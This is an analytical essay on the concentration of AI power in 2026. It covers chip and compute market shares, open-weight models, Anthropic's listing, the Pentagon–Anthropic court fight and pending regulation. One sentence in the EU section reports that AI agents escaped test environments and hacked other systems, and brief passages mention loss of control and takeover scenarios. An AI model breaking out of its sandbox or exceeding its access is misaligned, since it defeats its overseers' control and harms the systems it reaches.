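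Open-weight models could spread AI in a similar way. They limit what closed developers can charge, and nobody can recall the copies. Wheatley reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in...* (2026) that virtually all major Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, and that Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want American developers to do the same. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that the knowledge needed to train capable models is already widespread, and that better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost.

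Barak acknowledges that the comparison with personal computers is imperfect, because computers became smaller while leading AI systems keep getting bigger and need larger data centres. 80,000 Hours suggests that more companies could compete at the frontier if progress came from using more compute for each answer instead of for training. But that would still favour the owners of the most chips.

Cheap models are also less useful for spreading power if progress accelerates. Open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and those months would then mean a much larger gap in ability. An outdated model would still let a small business avoid high prices, but it might not be enough to protect a country from a hostile rival. New open models also depend on a limited number of developers, who could stop publishing them once they had a lead worth keeping.

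### Armies, laws and the people who enforce them

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a more capable AI doesn't automatically have more power. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the blogger dkalish explains that they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and the design of regulations. An AI could write an excellent plan for a war, but people would still have to give it control of an army, and a government could send police to its data centre.

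Those who already have power will resist losing it. 80,000 Hours points out that in democracies they include voters, the media and civil society, most of whom would lose if power became concentrated. People plotting a coup might also hesitate to use an AI they feared would turn on them, so doubts about alignment could make a coup less likely, at least until that problem is solved.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made a related objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Shib Magazine's *The Warning and the Fallout* quotes him as saying that the scenario assumes the leading AI improves rapidly while everyone else's abilities "stay in roughly the same place". He expects defenders to improve too, for example by detecting new pathogens early. Defenders could manage with weaker AI than the attacker's if defence is much easier than attack, but nobody knows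 whether defence will be that much easier.

Nuclear weapons give some states another way to resist. A country that can destroy its opponent's cities is hard to coerce, even for an opponent with far better AI. This would change if AI could find the country's submarines or shoot down its missiles. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) contains a debate over whether AGI will fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give more people the means of destruction.

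All these protections depend on people who can refuse orders, so they would weaken if armies and ministries replaced those people with AI from a single supplier. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly through such institutions. The AI Futures Project disputes this, and if it is right, governments would have less time to write rules for automated forces. A state strong enough to restrain an AI company could still use AI against its own citizens.

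### Whether risk warnings protect large firms

Some critics think talk of superintelligence itself helps concentrate power. In *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, Ahmed (2026) accuses AI firms of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over regulation. Narayanan, in *AI Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, says many proposed defences against superintelligence require concentrating both corporate and government power.

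The best evidence for this charge is that a ban on open-weight models would remove the cheapest competitors of companies that sell access to closed ones, and a licensing system would favour firms that can afford the paperwork and tests. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.04% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion, but 20% from one earning $100 million. Anthropic partly fits the critics' description. Wheatley reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is among the industry's biggest advocates of regulation, and that the company refused in July to endorse open-weight models.

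But a company can benefit from a warning that is both sincere and true. Many people who warn about superintelligence also want limits that would hurt the largest firms most. Borretti (2026), in *Possible Futures*, supports the campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international agreement to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause. Such limits would stop only the few companies that are close to superintelligence, so a small rival would lose little. Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the public's consent.

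Opponents of regulation have commercial interests too. Narayanan and Kapoor say that self-interested companies helped oppose California's AI safety bill, alongside scholars who thought the state was overstepping its authority. The charge of commercial self-interest is therefore more convincing against particular rules than against risk warnings in general. It is strongest against a rule that bans open models but leaves the leading closed ones alone, and weakest against one that limits the most powerful systems and exempts small developers.

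### The case for fewer controllers

Some concentration might make the world safer. 80,000 Hours lists three reasons, although it isn't convinced that they outweigh the dangers:

- A company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety in order to stay ahead.
- War between great powers would no longer be a risk if one country held all the power.
- Terrorists would be less likely to get help with a biological weapon if only one organisation had AI capable of providing it.

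Borretti adds that the harm need not be intentional. For example, a government laboratory could use AI to run many more experiments on dangerous pathogens and accidentally start a pandemic.

A simple formula shows why the number of users matters. If each of *n* users independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe in a year, then

chance of a catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a million, the annual risk is 0.0005% with five users and 63% with a million. The formula assumes nobody improves society's defences and each of the five is no more dangerous than an ordinary user. The second assumption is especially doubtful, because five people with sole control of the best AI could do things no ordinary user could.

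The journalist Derek Thompson favours restrictions for a similar reason. He argues that AI is unusual in developing dangerous abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no comparable bottleneck. They think other countries can match the best models within months, so a government that wanted a longer delay would need ever stricter controls on open models, paid access and perhaps even researchers' movements.

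Kapoor and Narayanan also think relying on a few models creates new dangers, because attackers can exploit one flaw in every service that uses the same model, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They would rather strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic biological material and helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software. They accept that a short restriction could give defenders time to prepare. In their earlier essay they conceded that promoting competition and open models might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Their disagreement with people who want AI to have fewer controllers therefore depends partly on whether superintelligence is coming.

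Having several developers could also improve safety. Millidge argues that if one AI will control everything, its makers have only one chance to align it. With many AI systems of similar strength, people could learn from an early failure while the other systems contained it. But competition might favour systems that spend less effort on helping people, and in the long run power could be dispersed among AI systems while ordinary people have none.

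Barak warns that a real threat is not reason enough to concentrate power. There were Soviet spies in the McCarthy era, and the National Security Agency faced real terrorists before Edward Snowden revealed its mass surveillance, but he thinks neither threat justified the loss of freedom. 80,000 Hours adds that a contest to become the sole controller could encourage reckless risks. Perry World House's contributors propose a compromise, an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military uses of AI from civilian ones. This could restrict the most dangerous systems without denying everyone else the benefits, although many abilities have both military and civilian uses.

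### What Altman and other AI leaders say

In an August 2026 interview with the podcaster David Senra, Sam Altman said he worried that a few companies or people would control AI and nobody else would have a say. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he said. He also thought fear of AI escaping human control could lead to that concentration of power, because frightened people would be willing to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety".

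Wheatley and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* both took this as a criticism of Amodei, who had warned in June that Anthropic's Mythos model posed serious risks to cybersecurity. Amodei also once suggested, while stressing his uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak, who wrote his essay after a discussion with Altman, thinks this looks close to a benevolent dictatorship.

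In August, TechRadar described Altman as opposing government regulation of AI. Revell (2026) reports in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* that in September Altman named loss of control and concentrated power as the two main dangers and welcomed a federal safety framework. In November, he and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to their systems' capabilities. Such limits would probably need an inspector with authority over every lab, and that authority would itself be a form of central control.

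These views suit the companies whose leaders hold them. OpenAI gains if it can release products freely, and Anthropic gains if customers and governments value caution. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it profits when more organisations run their own. Altman's support for dispersed control has also required little sacrifice from OpenAI so far. Unlike Anthropic, which has published no open-weight models, OpenAI published two in 2025, but its most powerful models remain closed. Altman's support would be more convincing if OpenAI published stronger models or gave outsiders prompt access to the systems its own staff use.

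### Observations that would favour dispersal

The most useful evidence would be the gap between companies' best models, including unreleased ones. Auditors should measure it in capability as well as months. If AI took over most research and the second and third companies still matched the leader on the same difficult tasks, the main argument for concentration would be much weaker. A widening gap that rivals couldn't close by buying more chips would be evidence against power staying dispersed.

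Sytsma recommends watching how fast companies put AI to use, how much they learn from that use and how much they invest in hardware. Power would be more likely to stay dispersed if an extra million customers hardly improved the leader's next model, or if rivals could quickly copy what the leader learned. It would also be a good sign if companies promptly sold their best internal models, or if developers released new open-weight models even though they had something to lose by doing so.

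Political evidence that power remains dispersed will probably be rarer but more direct. A leading AI company or a head of government might obey a court order to give up something valuable, or an army might replace one AI supplier with another without losing its ability to operate. Either event would be stronger evidence if it happened after AI had taken over much of the institution's work.

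## How concentrated control of AI is in 2026

The AI supply chain is much more concentrated at some stages than at others. One company manufactures most of the advanced chips, and another designs most of them. Five companies own most of the computing power, and three have the strongest public models.

### Chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by other companies, had 72.5% of the contract-manufacturing market in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. TSMC's share was a record (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026), up from 64.9% in the same series in the third quarter of 2024 (Taipei Times, 2024). Counterpoint Research's separate estimates also rose, from 69% in late 2024 to 73% in early 2026.

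Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results, so large firms count far more than small ones. The index is close to 0 in a market of countless tiny firms and 10,000 in a monopoly. For the ten largest contract chipmakers,

HHI = 72.5² + 5.9² + 5.4² + 3.9² + 3.2² + 2.3² + (4 × 0.8²) ≈ 5,350

Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. This market is as concentrated as one with 1.9 equal-sized firms, a figure found by dividing 10,000 by the index. These shares cover chips for phones and televisions as well as AI. TSMC's share of AI processors is probably higher, because it makes the main ones for Nvidia, Google and Amazon.

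Nvidia leads in AI chip design. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank's newsletter, puts its share of the market for AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models, at over 80%. Its share of the world's AI computing power must be lower, because some large companies design their own chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip. The world had about 20 million of these at the end of 2025. Google's TPUs supplied almost 4 million, and Amazon's chips at a single site in Indiana supplied another half a million. Together they made up about 22% of the total, before counting chips from AMD and Huawei.

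Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's market share in China has fallen to 55%, from the 95% it claimed before American sanctions, while Huawei has nearly 20%. Worldwide, however, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Of this, $60.1 billion came from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, and the rest from smaller clouds and other businesses, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

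Sales to those smaller customers almost tripled, which implies that sales to hyperscalers rose by about 71%. The hyperscalers' total capital spending has been growing at roughly the same rate, so their own chips don't seem to be displacing Nvidia's yet. But hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue fell from about 69% to 56% in a year, so more of its chips are now going to other owners. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share open-weight models.

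### Who owns the computing power

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about 25%. If the other four had equal shares of the remaining 46 percentage points, the five would contribute about 1,150 to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, and smaller owners would add very little. Unequal shares would raise the figure somewhat, but compute ownership is still far less concentrated than chipmaking.

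Estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute differ widely. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies together own just over 5%, less than any of the four largest American owners, and that their share has fallen. MUFG's chart, which also cites Epoch AI, gives China 15% and the United States 75%. In August, the AI Futures Project considered 12% a reasonable estimate for China.

Part of the difference may come from what each estimate counts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the lower figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggling alone probably doesn't explain the difference. One estimate put the number of advanced Nvidia chips smuggled into China in 2024 at over 100,000, but even 200,000 H100s would add only one percentage point to the lower figure.

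The HHI also depends on who counts as a single owner:

| What the index measures | HHI | Equal-sized owners or users that would give the same index |
|---|---|---|
| Contract chipmaking, by company | 5,350 | 1.9 |
| AI compute, by company that owns it | About 1,200 | About 8 |
| AI compute, by country (MUFG's shares) | About 5,900 | 1.7 |

Compute is fairly widely spread if Google and Microsoft make their own decisions, but it would be more concentrated than chipmaking if the American government could direct all the companies based in the United States. The rest of the world has little compute of its own to offset this. Poleg calculates in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power used to train the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

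### Who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use, so the ownership figures understate their position. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
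| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

If Epoch AI's 5% estimate is right, OpenAI used more computing power than all Chinese companies together owned. But the five developers are fairly evenly matched. Counting only their combined use, their HHI is about 2,200, close to the minimum of 2,000 for five users. The uncertainty intervals for the top two overlap so much that either could have used more.

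Together, the five used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the compute in operation if chips take three months to install. Their share is probably rising, since OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years while the world's stock only tripled in 2025. The rankings may also have changed. Epoch AI reported in May that Anthropic had agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site, for up to $15 billion a year.

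### Models and customers

OpenAI dominated the market with GPT-4 in 2023. By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had models near the top of the public rankings. The lead in public models has therefore become less concentrated, while chipmaking and compute ownership have become more concentrated.

Among independent developers, OpenAI has the most users, around one billion, but Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Exact market shares aren't available because Todd's revenue totals for the leading companies exclude Google's Gemini. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year, far more than any developer that sells only open-weight models.

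### Falling prices and the lag behind the leaders

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell about 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only 47-fold in 18 months.

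At the average rate, a buyer with a smaller budget has to wait this long to afford a result that a richer buyer can afford today:

years of waiting = log(ratio of the budgets) ÷ log(13)

A buyer with a hundredth of the budget waits 1.8 years for the same ability, and one with a thousandth waits 2.7 years. Cheaper AI therefore spreads any given ability quickly, but it doesn't help poorer buyers catch up with richer ones who keep buying the newest models.

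The AI Futures Project reported in August that the best Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is also a rough guide to the gap between open and closed models. The project suspected that the index understated the gap, because if China were only four months behind, it should already have had a model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and the project thought China probably didn't.

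The compute figures are another reason to think so. The compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a country with a fifth as much compute would be about a year behind if nothing else mattered. Epoch AI's ownership figures show the five American companies with about 14 times as much compute as all Chinese companies, which would put China more than a year and a half behind. Chinese developers may have made up much of the difference by using compute more efficiently or copying American methods, or they may have tuned their models to the benchmarks. If they relied on copying, they could fall further behind once American companies stopped releasing their best models.

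### Models that companies hold back

Public comparisons leave out the models that companies use only internally. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts came from an unreleased model, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration included unreleased models.

The delay before release adds to the gap between a company and open-weight developers. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open-weight developer matches it four months after the release. The gap measured from the release is four months, but the company had the model seven months before anyone could download an equivalent. If the company never released the model, public tests wouldn't show the gap.

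About a billion people use OpenAI's products, but an unreleased model may be available only to its developer's staff (about 5,300 people at Anthropic) and a few testers. Developers rarely announce when they finish training a model, so outsiders can't tell whether the delay before release is growing.

### Wealth from Anthropic's share listing

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first share sale, and later purchases by the underwriters brought the total to about $93.5 billion (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, 2026). The company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, ABC News, 2026). Apple was worth $5.1 trillion, Microsoft $3.8 trillion and Nvidia $3.6 trillion.

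Anthropic's shares fell the next day. Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, gives a value of $1.175 trillion after the fall, but also gives a "fully diluted" value of about $1.6 trillion (80% of $2 trillion), which includes shares that employees and others have a right to but don't yet hold. Much of the apparent drop from $1.75 trillion therefore comes from counting shares differently.

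The holdings of Anthropic's staff and seven founders were worth about $433 billion at the close of the first day of trading, according to *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026). Fore put the total closer to $350 billion after the shares fell to around $88, although the price drop alone would have reduced it only to about $390 billion. At the offer price of $83, there were 598 employees who weren't founders with at least $100 million each.

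The financier Steven Rattner compared the $433 billion with the wealth of the poorest third of American households. *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) puts those households' combined net worth at $432 billion, or less than $10,000 for each of about 45 million families. The comparison is striking partly because these families own so little after debts.

Herbst also cites Federal Reserve figures showing that the richest 1% of households held 32.5% of American wealth in the second quarter of 2026, the highest share since the series began in 1989, while the poorer half held 2.3%. Even if all $433 billion were new wealth and belonged to the richest 1%, their share would rise only to about 32.7%. One company's staff can therefore become extremely rich without much effect on national inequality. Rising share prices across the market affect it far more, because the richest households already own most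 of the shares.

Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of shareholders' votes but only around a tenth of the shares on a fully diluted basis. They can outvote Amazon and Google, whose combined stakes are worth about $316 billion, more than twice the founders' combined holdings. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges aren't legally binding. Dario Amodei, one of the founders, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society".

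### The labour share

American workers' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If that continues, workers' share for all of 2026 will be the smallest in nearly a century.

The official labour share was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, also a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It is higher because it covers a different part of the economy and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work.

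Most of the decline in labor's share of US national income happened before AI could have caused it. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said the share stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001 (EconoTimes, 2026, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*). It has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). Economist Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon says the recent productivity gains also predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*).

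Todd's figures suggest that AI was saving workers perhaps 1.7% of their time at the end of 2025. If output rose by that much and employers kept the entire gain, AI would have reduced a labour share of 55% to about 54.1%.

AI can also lower the share without replacing anyone, because companies that sell AI equipment make large profits. Nvidia's quarterly net income rose from $31.9 billion to $65.3 billion in a year. Over a full year, that increase would equal about 0.4% of the American economy, although some of it may not count as domestic income. Together, the two effects would lower the share by a little over one percentage point, while the share has fallen by at least seven points since 2001. Both estimates are on the high side, so AI's true contribution is probably smaller. But AI use has grown since 2025, and a similar calculation a year from now could give a larger figure.

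These numbers also complicate Trammell and Patel's proposed test, which treats a capital share well above 40% as a sign that AI is replacing workers. The official American share is already 47% if all income that doesn't go to labour counts as capital income. But by that definition it has been between 43% and 46% in most years since 2010, so a sharp rise in several countries would be better evidence than any particular level.

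### Market shares and political control

Economic concentration is high and mostly rising in AI chipmaking and compute ownership, and the gains have made a small number of people very rich. But governments can so far still restrain AI companies, so a large market share doesn't give a company political control.

Nvidia's position in China is the clearest example of governments limiting a dominant chip company. American export controls stopped many of its sales there, and the Chinese government has pushed data centres to use domestic chips. In its forecast for the next quarter, Nvidia assumes it will sell no data-centre processors in China. TSMC's share of chipmaking is almost as large as Nvidia's share of its own market, but TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, and governments can restrict where those chips go.

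Wealth can buy some political influence. Elon Musk, who became the first trillionaire when SpaceX went public in June, spent nearly $500 million on the 2026 midterm elections, about 0.05% of a trillion-dollar fortune. He later said he regretted it, according to an ABC News headline. Many other rich people and organisations can spend on elections, and voters can reject the candidates they support.

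The HHI could also stay low while political control became extremely concentrated. If a president gained the power to direct the five largest owners of compute, each company would keep its present share and the HHI by company would remain around 1,200, but one person would control about 71% of the world's AI compute.

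## Whether governments and companies can check each other

If AI concentrates power, a government or an AI company will most likely hold it, so it matters a lot whether each can restrain the other. In nonplus's estimates, heads of government are involved in more than half of the risk, partly because a government can step in when a company becomes too powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that a government running its own AI project would have no authority above it, and only other countries could make it share control. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is unusually good evidence of what happens when a state and a leading AI company disagree.

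### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The company's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose and attack targets by itself. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon did with Claude and had no technical way to enforce these limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

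In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats conflicted, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous for the military to use and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

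Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, who had set out the government's reasons in a four-page memo, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

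Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* explains that the judges gave more weight to the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war than to one company's financial losses. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Anthropic lost its access to Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. Defence contractors could use Claude only in work that wasn't for the Pentagon.

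In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, had given the company no hearing beforehand, and had exceeded its legal authority. By then the government had largely abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could disable Claude after delivery. Undisputed evidence showed that a model does not change after delivery, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it. A week after the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the second law did remain in force.

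On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation by two votes to one. The two cases compare as follows:

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which dates from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage or otherwise "manipulate" a product |
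| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped government users from getting what they asked for. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They accepted that the company can't alter a delivered model, but said that it shapes each new version and that the Pentagon can't keep using old ones forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought "manipulate" covered only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic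 would have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The majority's reading could apply to almost any AI supplier, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. The government had conceded in California that Claude itself was no riskier than other AI models whose workings nobody fully understands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court hadn't answered by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small record to predict from.

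### How much each side could do to the other

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. It could afford to fight because most of its fast-growing revenue came from elsewhere. A start-up whose main customer was the military would probably have signed. From late March, Lin's injunction also protected Anthropic against the broadest measures, so its success doesn't show that it could have withstood them for long.

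Anthropic kept both its limits, but this did little to stop the government from doing what the limits forbade. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included safeguards, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff.

A company's refusal restrains a state only if every capable supplier refuses. If each of *n* suppliers independently refuses with probability *p*, then

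chance that all refuse = pⁿ

If three suppliers each have even odds of refusing, independently of one another, the chance that all of them refuse is 12.5%. With ten suppliers, it is about 0.1%. Competition between AI companies therefore makes their refusals a weaker check on a government, though it also makes it harder for one company to dominate that government. A company has more leverage when its model is clearly the best. In April, while the government was defending its ban in court, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's new Mythos model.

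The Pentagon had some reason to fear depending on one company. In Cotra's scenario, a company gains power over a government by training the AI that the government's army relies on. Michael said Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. No army would want to make that call during a battle. But the Pentagon could have avoided this dependence by buying from another company, which Lin agreed it was free to do.

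### Voluntary promises and binding rules for companies

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

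On 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December each company must have both an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

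Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company that misses these dates faces no penalty. The companies also hire the auditors, who therefore have a commercial reason not to upset them. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Until it does, the accord is no more enforceable than the capability limits OpenAI's leaders have proposed.

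The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can compel companies to provide information. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported that the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and people at other AI companies. Anthropic said the investigation could force it to change how it designs its models.

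The FTC's authority here covers unfair or deceptive practices. That authority is poorly suited to a model that a company uses only internally, because no consumer has bought it. But it could make some voluntary promises matter more, since a company that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned might be deceiving its customers. The investigation began in the summer, while Anthropic was suing the government, so some readers might suspect further retaliation. The subpoena to OpenAI, which had signed a deal with the Pentagon, is some evidence against that.

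The European Commission has broader powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). A company with $45 billion in yearly revenue would pay at most $1.35 billion, so losing European customers could easily cost it more than the fine.

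According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on the 4th that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). If they are right, the Commission has least authority over unreleased models, the ones most likely to give a company a decisive lead.

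### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main American bills on frontier AI was law on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes how they differ:

| Bill | Main sponsor or status | What distinguishes it |
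|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

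The SAFE AI Act would provide the most oversight of unreleased models, because evaluators inside a company could see them. A rule that applies only at release, like the MONITOR Act's approval requirement, might never apply to a model that a company kept for its own research. But most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't apply until July 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher.

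### China

Chinese AI companies have much less protection from their government. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public an AI service that could sway opinion. Regulators can demand details of the training data, and the rules forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

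A Chinese company that refused the army, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, would have to appeal to courts led by the Communist Party. The 2023 measures do leave companies some freedom, since they exempt AI that a company develops but does not offer to the public. The government also cannot recall the open-weight models that Chinese developers have already published.

### What restrains governments

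The courts were the strongest check on the American government in this dispute, but they were slow. Anthropic waited 27 days for its first injunction and almost seven months for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, AI advances as much in seven months as it used to in about 13. If research accelerated further, a government could gain a lasting advantage from an illegal order before any court struck it down.

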